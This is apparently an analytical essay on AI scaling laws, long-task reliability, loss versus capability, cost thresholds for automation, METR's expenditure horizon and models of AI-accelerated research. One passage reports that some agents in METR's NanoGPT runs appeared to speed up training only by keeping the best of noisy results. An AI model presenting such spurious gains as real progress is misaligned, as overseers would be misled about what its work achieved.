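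accuracy ∝ compute^(1/20), so compute ∝ accuracy^20

Doubling accuracy means halving the loss, which takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. The powers for data and parameters are roughly 11 and 13, so the same improvement takes about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the required resources grew this fast. Ord thinks better methods don't help much either. Even if they cut the compute needed for every level of accuracy to a third, the next doubling of accuracy would still take about a million times as much compute as the last one.

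The arithmetic is right, but 1/loss makes progress look small. In Ord's example the loss falls from 6 to 3, which doubles 1/loss but raises the geometric mean probability of the correct token 20-fold, from 0.25% to 5%. The simple law also leaves out irreducible loss. If the loss above that floor falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, as Liu and Gore argue, then halving it takes 64 times the compute. Ord points out that DeepMind's later Chinchilla curve bends away from a power law and concludes that scaling is even worse than the 2020 law implies, but a floor would produce the same bend. Returns to compute diminish steeply on any of these measures, though a developer can plan for a 64-fold increase in compute but not a million-fold one.

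Ord thinks scaling may still be a good investment, because real-world impacts may scale much better than the metric. Under the 20th-power rule, doubling compute raises accuracy by 3.5%, so returns to investment increase if a model that much more accurate earns more than twice as much. Ord thinks increasing returns would explain why a few companies each spend as much as they can. Early believers in scaling also saw that a big company could afford training runs thousands of times larger, and that the result might be a technology able to replace more than half of human labor.

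### Small errors and long tasks

Ord does not explain how a slightly more accurate model would become much more valuable. *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), a short forum post, proposes a mechanism. Most benchmarks behind the pessimistic charts test single steps, such as answering a question, while much of the economic value of AI should come from tasks with many steps. The post assumes that each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and that the task fails if any step fails. The chance of completing a task with *k* steps is then *p*^*k*. On a 100-step task, raising *p* from 98% to 99% raises the success rate from 13% to 37%.

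The post called this improvement exponential. nostalgebraist replied in a comment that *p*^*k* is only a power of *p*, and that it is more useful to fix the success rate and solve for the length of the task. For a success rate of one half,

*H* = ln 2 / (−ln *p*)

When *p* is close to 1, *H* is about 0.69 divided by the error rate.

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
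|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the feasible task ten times as long. As the last column shows, a user who needs 99% reliability can delegate tasks only about a seventieth as long as one who accepts 50%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that task length can grow exponentially even as gains on single steps shrink. If the length starts at one step and doubles every period, the success rate per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so progress would seem to be running out on a chart of single-step accuracy.

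Another test of the idea used a task so simple that a model could fail it only through unreliability. Each model received a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

Seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did this without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best model's chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant 99% success rate per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models stayed error-free for significantly more turns, although a first-turn test would hardly have distinguished them from smaller ones.

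A second experiment measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of 2025, could add no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, could add more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, Claude 4 Sonnet would make about one error in 1,900 steps and GPT-5 about one in 10,000, a difference of only 0.04 percentage points in success rate per step.

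These results are good evidence that tests of short tasks can hide large differences between models, but weaker evidence that scaling is worth its cost. Sinha and colleagues had at most four model sizes from any one family, too few to fit a scaling law, and they acknowledge that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Whether compounding beats diminishing returns

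Compounding turns a lower error rate into longer tasks, but developers still have to pay for the lower error rate. Let the error rate per step fall with compute *C* as a power law:

1 − *p* = *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

Since *H* is about 0.69/(1 − *p*), task length grows as *C*^*α*. The table assumes that compute grows 5× a year.

| *α* | Compute needed to double task length | Growth in task length per year |
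|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 million× | 1.08× |
| 1/6 | 64× | 1.3× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 2.2× |
| 1 | 2× | 5× |
| 1.5 | 1.6× | 11× |

Task length grows exponentially over time in every row because compute does. But when *α* is below one, each additional chip adds less task length than the one before. If *α* is 0.05, doubling task length takes about a million times the compute, so the paradox remains. Whether long tasks resolve the paradox therefore depends on *α*, which neither the post nor the experiments measured.

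Past trends give a rough estimate of *α*. METR's time horizon grew about 3.3× a year over the long run, and Ho and colleagues estimate that effective compute grew about 15× a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second gives an *α* of 0.44. For the recent period, growth of 10× a year in the horizon and 50× a year in effective compute gives 0.59, or 0.85 if effective compute grew only 15× a year. These values assume that the number of steps in a task is proportional to the time it takes people. Like the other ratios of growth rates, they do not show that compute caused the improvement. They suggest much milder diminishing returns than Ord's formula does.

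Recent returns look even better when measured against physical compute alone. The horizon has grown 10× a year and training compute about 5×, which gives an *α* of 1.4. But much of the horizon's growth came from better methods, so a developer could not have achieved it just by buying more chips.

Task length is also an imperfect measure of value. A customer who can divide a ten-hour job into ten one-hour pieces and check each one quickly gains little from a model that can do all ten hours at once. A longer horizon is most valuable when the work is hard to divide or when each piece takes a person a long time to check.

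### Related errors and repaired ones

Real errors are not independent, which can raise or lower success on long tasks. A model that succeeds at 98% of steps on half of its tasks and 100% on the other half averages 99%, and it completes 57% of 100-step tasks. A model that succeeds at 99% of steps on every task completes only 37%. Concentrating the errors in some tasks raises overall success, but a customer with only the harder tasks sees a success rate of 13%.

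Sinha and colleagues found that models make more new errors when their earlier answers contain more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy on the hundredth turn. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but a history full of mistakes still made them less accurate. This is likely because training on text teaches models to continue in the style of what came before.

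Self-conditioning cannot shorten *H* as the formula defines it, because the task has already failed once the history contains a mistake. It matters in ordinary work, where a person would notice a mistake and carry on. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. Their accuracy on the hundredth turn stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting earlier turns helped other models, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

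A model that corrects its own errors can complete longer tasks without improving its success rate per step. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps contain an error that makes the task fail. It can then complete a 693-step task half the time, compared with a 69-step task without repairs. Errors the model cannot detect limit this gain. If they are a tenth of the total, repairing all the others lets the model complete tasks at most ten times as long. Checking for errors also uses compute on every task, which a calculation based on training compute leaves out.

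### What loss says about abilities

The compounding argument does not apply directly to loss, because an error in predicting a token is often not an error in the work. There are many ways to write a correct program, and predicting the exact wording of one includes guessing its comments and variable names. When OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability that its models gave to a typical 100-token passage rose by a factor of *e*^15, or about three million, but their chance of writing a correct program did not necessarily rise by as much.

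The connection between loss and ability therefore has to come from observation. Pachocki associates particular abilities with successive levels of loss in OpenAI's models. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists these pairings in order.

| Loss | Geometric mean probability of the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
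| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning, which later reasoning models built on |
| Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet specified |

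Rises of a few percentage points in the middle column accompany very large changes in what models can do. But OpenAI matched the abilities to the levels after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. The entry for 0.68–0.70 is a prediction, but it names no ability, so it would be hard to say that it had failed.

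Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's test text either, so it is unclear how much progress a given fall in loss represents. If the floor is 0.3, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed a quarter of the excess loss. If it is 0.6, the same drop removed about half. With excess loss inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute, the first case is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by about 5, and the second by about 53. 杨 reports that Pachocki acknowledges this problem and expects small reductions near the floor to bring large gains in intelligence.

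Loss is a much better guide to capability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models trained on a fixed mix of data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, length of training or architecture. The relation between loss and performance varies greatly by task, and on some tasks lower loss does not always bring better performance. The similarity between models with equal loss fits Kaplan's view that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer comparing two experimental runs on the same data can rely on loss more than an outsider comparing models from different years.

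Reinforcement learning weakens the relation further. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

At Epoch AI's rate of about five points per doubling, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to a time horizon roughly 20 times as long. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. It scores 10 points above GPT-4o, so better pretraining also improved capability, but by less than reasoning training did. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite having similar losses.

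### How fast models improve at the same loss

Ivanov estimates that open-weight models gain 6.9 ECI points a year at a fixed loss (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the yearly gain at the open frontier (interval 35% to 75%). At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, this is enough to make the horizon grow about 2.6× a year with no improvement in loss.

Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores among models ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, but all of the models were released within 18 months of each other. Ivanov says it is far from certain that the result applies to the leading closed models. One reason for doubt is that open-weight models may have gained from distillation, in which case some of their improvement at a fixed loss depended on falling losses in other models.

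Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Ivanov infers that such a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, give or take the width of the interval. The slowdown may be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else. They could also satisfy a cap without making their models less capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite however capable it is.

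The gains from post-training vary across tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from several thousand open-weight models to estimate the score that the best 2% of models reach after post-training at each level of pretraining compute. The estimates follow S-curves when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 operations, for example, the estimated score is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

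On the broad exam MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the attainable level, which suggests that post-training adds little knowledge. On mathematics and instruction-following, they scored far below it. The attainable score in mathematics also kept rising over time at fixed compute. But on four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period predicted the next period's models well, and Zhang and colleagues describe these four as comparatively stable. However, their later test periods were only three months long. If efficiency grows 3× a year, it grows by about a third in three months, which could easily go unnoticed.

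A model's loss or compute can thus be used to predict what it knows most reliably and how well it reasons least reliably. Reasoning matters more than knowledge for coding and other long tasks, which make up much of the commercial demand for recent models.

### When a better score is worth money

A small improvement can be worth a great deal if it takes a model past the point where using it becomes cheaper than paying a person. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and never gets it wrong. A model does it for $5, but each failure costs $1,000 to put right. If the model succeeds with probability *q*, its expected cost is

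$5 + $1,000 × (1 − *q*)

| Success rate | Expected cost of using the model | Saving compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $505 | None |
| 90% | $105 | None |
| 91% | $95 | $5 |
| 95% | $55 | $45 |
| 99% | $15 | $85 |

Progress from 50% to 90% is worth nothing to this employer. Going from 90% to 91% makes the task worth automating, and going from 91% to 99% saves another $80 per task. Rapid progress on the benchmark would therefore have no economic effect, and the large effect would come only after progress had slowed.

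The transition is less sudden across the whole economy because failures cost more in some tasks than in others. At these prices, a model is worth using when a failure costs less than $95/(1 − *q*), so halving the error rate doubles the failure cost that employers can tolerate. If tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of that cost, each halving makes the same number of additional tasks worth automating, and steady progress on Constantin's error-rate scale would produce a steady flow of newly automated work. If tasks are instead bunched around similar failure costs, a modest gain in reliability would make many of them worth automating at once. No survey of failure costs exists to show which is closer to the truth.

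Large gains in a score can also have little practical effect because the skill is already widely available. GPT-5 could add five times as many numbers as Claude 4 Sonnet, but any spreadsheet can add them all without a mistake. In other cases the measure captures only part of the job. Writing more code, for example, helps only to the extent that writing code was the bottleneck. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model increased the amount of code its staff merged by 8×, while the self-reported gain in productivity was about 4×, and people are not very good at estimating their own productivity.

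### Comparing models with people at the same budget

METR's expenditure horizon, proposed in July 2026, measures usefulness in dollars. It applies to problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. One curve shows how much improvement people achieve at each level of spending, and another shows the same for an AI agent, including the cost of its experiments. Agents tend to achieve more per dollar at first and then stop finding improvements. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross, beyond which the money is better spent on people.

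METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, using its estimate of $2,500 of human work per 1% improvement for the first curve. For the second curve, it ran six agents starting from the March 2026 record and gave each access to four H100 servers for experiments. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

A horizon of $3,000 means that the agent's total improvement at that point was about 1.2%, which is what people would have achieved for the same money. It does not mean that the agent saved $3,000. If the agent had found the first 1% for $500, it would have replaced $2,500 of human work and saved $2,000, and spending more on it after that would have been wasteful. METR suggests this saving as a second measure, closer to economic value but harder to estimate.

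Some of the progress measured in these runs was not real. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to speed up training, but when METR ran their final programs again, they were no faster than the starting point. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps the best of many noisy results will seem to make progress even if its changes have no effect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did speed up training, but METR thought that even for the best models, only about 70% of changes were good enough for the maintainer to accept.

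Running a second agent does not double the gain. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples cheaply, but a second agent of the same height then has none left within reach. A model can therefore be far cheaper than a person for the first thousand dollars and still make little difference to the whole project.

The price of human work is the least certain part of the estimate. If a 1% improvement costs people $5,000, an agent that levels off at 1.2% has a horizon of $6,000 instead of $3,000. Comparisons between agents would mostly hold, because all the horizons would lengthen together. The measure also doesn't cover people and agents working together, which may be the more common arrangement, and it would overstate the ability of a model whose developer had trained it on the speedrun.

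Unlike loss or an index score, the expenditure horizon accounts for both the quality of the work and its cost, which an employer has to weigh. The horizon becomes undefined once agents give better value than people at every budget, because their curves no longer cross. METR would then measure the return to spending on agents directly, in dollars for each 1% improvement, as it now does for people.

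## Forecasting when inputs slow or AI does the research

Extending a straight line into the future assumes that its inputs will keep growing as they have. The line should bend down if developers run short of money, chips or electricity. It might bend up if AI systems take over much of the research, because each improvement would then add to the effort behind the next one. Both could happen in the same years.

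### When compute grows more slowly

Suppose the 14-point annual rise in ECI comes with effective compute growing 12× a year, 4× from physical compute and 3× from efficiency. Twelvefold growth is 3.58 doublings, so each doubling corresponds to 3.9 points. If growth in physical compute falls to 2× a year, the forecast depends on how fast efficiency then grows.

| Efficiency growth | Points a year if compute grows 4× | If compute grows 2× | If compute stops growing |
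|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3× a year | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Depends partly on scale | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 14 | 7 | 0 |

In the top row, effective compute grows 6× a year (2.58 doublings) instead of 12×. The middle row uses the earlier example in which an existing method's advantage grows as compute to the power 0.3. Scaling up then supplies half as many doublings of efficiency as before, while new methods keep arriving at the old rate. In the bottom row, the yearly doublings of compute and efficiency both halve, so the points halve too.

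The calculation assumes that every doubling of effective compute immediately adds the same number of points, whether it comes from chips or methods, and that AI systems help with research no more than they do now. The 12× is also uncertain. With compute growing 5× a year and efficiency 10×, halving the yearly doublings of compute would leave a gain of 11 points a year if efficiency growth were unaffected, and still 7 if it slowed in proportion. Whether efficiency depends on compute therefore matters more to this forecast than how fast efficiency is growing today.

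Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the proportional case for METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and efficiency follows the law of motion used to estimate *r*, with experimental compute as the only research input. Once growth settles down, efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the total, then

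future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

where all the growth rates are in log points. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending imply slower growth from about 2028. With those projections as input, the formula gives 2033 instead of 2029 as the year models reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

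A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles twice a year for three years and once a year after that. A milestone five doublings away is not delayed. One eight doublings away takes five years instead of four, and one twelve doublings away takes nine instead of six.

To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared large and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points. The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because the Llama models all trained on the same amount of text regardless of size. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this evidence decisive. It also tests only half of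 the model, because comparing models trained with the same methods cannot show whether better methods would arrive more slowly if experimental compute grew more slowly.

Later evidence counts somewhat against strict proportionality. The horizon's growth sped up from about 3.3× a year to 10×, and Epoch AI saw capabilities improve in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. The model could still be correct, because compute for experiments may have grown faster, but forecasters can no longer assume that the old ratio of horizon growth to compute growth is fixed.

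The projected dates are also outdated. A month of work is about 167 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons double every three and a half months, a model would reach 167 hours in early 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The forecasting model would then imply no delay for that milestone, although it would still imply delays for longer tasks and higher reliability.

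Compute growth may slow earlier or later than OpenAI's projections imply. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Compute growth therefore depends partly on progress, and a forecast that takes it as given omits this feedback.

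### The feedback condition

In the law of motion, efficiency *A* grows at the rate *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*), where *R* is research effort. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* is proportional to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*λ* − *β*) = *A*^(*β*(*r* − 1))

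because *r* is *λ*/*β*. Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if *r* is above one, slows down if *r* is below one, and stays exponential if *r* is exactly one. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β*(1 − *r*)) times as long as the one before. The table sets *β* to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Change in time from one doubling to the next | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000×) |
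|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% more | 15 years |
| 0.9 | 7% more | 7.0 years |
| 1 | None | 5.0 years |
| 1.07 | 5% less | 4.1 years |
| 1.5 | 29% less | 1.7 years |
| 2 | 50% less | 1.0 year |

Any constant *r* above one implies infinite efficiency in a finite time, which only shows that *r* cannot stay constant forever. When *r* is just above one, progress accelerates only slightly. At 1.07, the time per doubling halves only after 14 doublings, when efficiency has risen about 20,000-fold. Knowing whether *r* is just above or just below one therefore does little to help forecast the next three years.

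The speed also depends on *β*. Forethought sets *λ* to 1, so *β* equals 1/*r*. With *r* at 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last instead of 23%.

The first doubling may also take less than six months. Forethought expects that, soon after full automation, AI systems would supply far more research labor than people do now, which might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. An *r* below one rules out a lasting acceleration, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in those ten months. With an *r* of 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than five.

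### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

Treating research effort as proportional to efficiency assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

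Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on them. If an AI model writes better code with the same compute, that counts as a gain in efficiency. Compute here means what developers use to run AI models, which determines how many automated researchers they have. Tadepalli's model holds chips and human staff fixed.

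Faster automated work can raise research output only so much if people still have to do the remaining tasks. The limit depends on how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and the work needs every task in fixed proportions, unlimited automated labor raises output at most tenfold. At the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses as a baseline, the limit is about 370-fold.

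Capability cannot sustain an acceleration on its own either. When AI takes on more kinds of task, the same chips have to cover all of them, and the supply of automated labor does not grow. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires two separate returns to exceed one. Both are ratios of growth rates in log points a year:

efficiency returns = *g*_ν / *g*_R

capability returns = (*k* × *s* × *g*_h) / ((1 − *σ*) × *g*_R)

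The baseline values are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *g*_ν | Growth in efficiency at fixed tasks | 0.92 (2.5× a year) |
| *g*_R | Growth in research staff | 0.86 (2.4× a year) |
| *g*_h | Growth in the time horizon | 1.93 (6.9× a year) |
| *s* | Share of horizon growth due to better methods | 0.46 |
| *k* | How quickly work thins out as tasks get longer | 1.31 |
| *σ* | How easily one research task substitutes for another | 0.61 |

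No public record shows what share of AI research AI can do, so Tadepalli uses the time horizon to infer how that share grows. The times people took to complete 96 METR tasks serve as a guide to how research work divides between short and long tasks. With *k* at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people had to do 40% of the work, one doubling would leave them with 16% and another with about 6.5%. The forecast counts only 46% of the horizon's growth, because the rest came from larger training runs, which the scenario rules out.

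Tadepalli then drew all six inputs 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence.

| | Baseline | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, since the ranges are judgments and the data are noisy. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of simulations, and that comparison does not depend on the growth of research staff, because that growth divides both ratios.

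Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

The baseline of 1.07 could easily be wrong in either direction. It counts only staff as research effort. With the broader measure that includes compute, which grows about 3.2× a year, the efficiency returns fall to 0.8. Ho's best guess of 10× a year for efficiency would raise them to 2.7, though that guess is about efficiency in training models rather than running them. The capability figure rests on the assumption that AI research resembles METR's software tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic grading. If long research projects are harder to specify or check, a longer horizon lets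 AI automate less of the remaining work than the formula implies.

In the model, an AI system with better judgment than any human researcher about which ideas to pursue would count only as more efficient at that task. People also always keep some share of the work, so the model cannot describe what happens after full automation.

### Three forecasts that are closer than they look

Forethought assumes full automation and thinks it at least decently likely that progress would then accelerate on fixed hardware. It puts *r* between 0.5 and 2 in that case, and only the efficiency condition applies because no human tasks remain. Tadepalli's simulations come out close to even. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is now too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

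Cunningham and colleagues follow the loop one step at a time. More research effort raises efficiency, higher efficiency raises capability, and greater capability adds to research effort. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the three effects is above one:

*r* × 6.5 × (gain in research effort per ECI point) > 1

The 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 4.5 points per doubling. If *r* is 1, each ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching between them made its research 15% more productive.

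To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold.

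An average over 16 points can hide a much steeper recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the first 11.5 points and again over the last 4.5, the recent gain would already be at the threshold. The threshold also depends on *r*. It is about 31% per point at *r* = 0.5 and about 9% at *r* = 1.7, the top of the range that Cunningham and colleagues' efficiency estimate allows. The rough estimate of the current gain is also 9%. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over the period, but rather weak evidence about late 2026.

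The conclusions differ mostly because they are about different points in time. AI may help too little today to sustain an acceleration, but it may be able to sustain one once it can perform nearly all research tasks. All three conclusions depend on an *r* whose plausible range runs from well below one to well above it, so there is less disagreement about the evidence than the headlines suggest.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

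The main objection to all of these forecasts is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A million automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues instead model experimental compute as the only input to research, so automated labor has no effect, and with fixed chips progress must slow as ideas get harder to find. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-driven acceleration by assumption.

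In an intermediate case, research effort combines AI labor, with weight *w*, and experimental compute, with weight 1 − *w*. If labor rises with efficiency while experimental compute stays fixed, effort is proportional to *A*^*w*, and the growth rate of efficiency varies as *A*^(*β*(*wr* − 1)). Acceleration then requires *wr* > 1, so the more weight experimental compute has, the larger *r* must be.

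| Weight on labor | *r* needed | *w* × *r* if efficiency grows 3× a year | *w* × *r* if it grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| One third | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last two columns use the earlier growth rates for staff (2.3×) and experimental compute (4×). If labor's weight is only a third, even the high estimate of efficiency growth is not enough. Fixed weights may also overstate the effect of extra labor, because its value could fall more sharply when each researcher has very little compute. There has been one attempt to measure how well labor and experimental compute replace each other, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as inconclusive.

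Forethought's best reply is that efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The number of experiments then rises with *A*, just as labor does, and the condition goes back to *r* > 1. This works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. If they must test each idea in a run that uses, for example, 1% of the company's chips, they can still run only a hundred tests at a time, no matter how efficient training becomes.

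Some experiments are informative at small scale. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was predicting how a known method would scale. It is harder to tell whether a new method will keep its advantage in a large model, and some that looked good in small tests have disappointed. Automated researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, and concentrate on areas such as prompting that need little compute. Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 for *r* already partly allows for the objection.

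Training time is a related problem because each generation of models may take months to train before it can help build the next. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, would allow a run with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it. That seems right if efficiency keeps rising quickly, but whether it will is disputed.

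### What AI has contributed to research so far

Tests of AI on research tasks have given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that in developers' own evaluations, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Benchmark problems also differ from those in training a real language model, so these results are only a rough guide to how much research AI could take over.

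The evidence on research judgment is mixed too. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025), who found that AI-generated ideas for AI research received high ratings relative to people's ideas. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found that AI systems had weaknesses in both research taste and carrying ideas out.

Judgment does seem to be improving. In an Anthropic comparison of choices made during AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But carrying out a research project takes more than making good individual choices.

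If AI were already transforming research, public records of discovery should show it. In an August 2026 note, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR looked for changes of slope in these records and found very different patterns by field.

Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. The developers of cURL, a program for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the count was 6 in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI systems or AI security companies found many of these. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose much less, and many of the new ones in cURL were minor.

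METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers posted each month on one large preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, to 743, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. That assessment is already out of date. According to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), Anthropic mathematicians and Claude had by late November published a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is about 17 million lines long.

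METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series in optimization, the field closest to algorithmic efficiency. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and contributors credited a language model for only one change to its code, which increased its speed by 0.6%. An AI system cut the record for training a small image classifier by 23%, which was not unusual for that contest. Contributors credited AI for five NanoGPT records, which made up a fairly small share of total progress. Regular NanoGPT records since September 2025 might reflect AI help that contributors did not mention.

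METR's note lists several possible reasons for the difference. People have spent heavily on using AI to find vulnerabilities, and models may be better at some kinds of discovery. AI companies also have strong reasons to keep efficiency gains secret. Anthropic limits the help that the public version of Fable 5 gives with frontier model development, so outsiders working on optimization may not have had full use of its abilities. The flat public record is therefore better evidence about public projects than about work inside the leading companies.

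The internal gains that companies have announced are real, but they often affect only one part of the work. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, made one important calculation in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. If AI can improve only some parts of training, the other parts soon take up most of the compute. When two steps each use half the compute, reducing one to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that fade unless AI learns to improve the remaining parts.

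*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, predicts that progress will come in spurts for another reason. Each new model quickly makes the discoveries within its reach, then stalls until a stronger one arrives. Overall progress may still look smooth, because frequent releases can hide the stalls and human discoveries give AI systems new material to work on. A forecaster should at least avoid extrapolating from the burst of results that follows a release.

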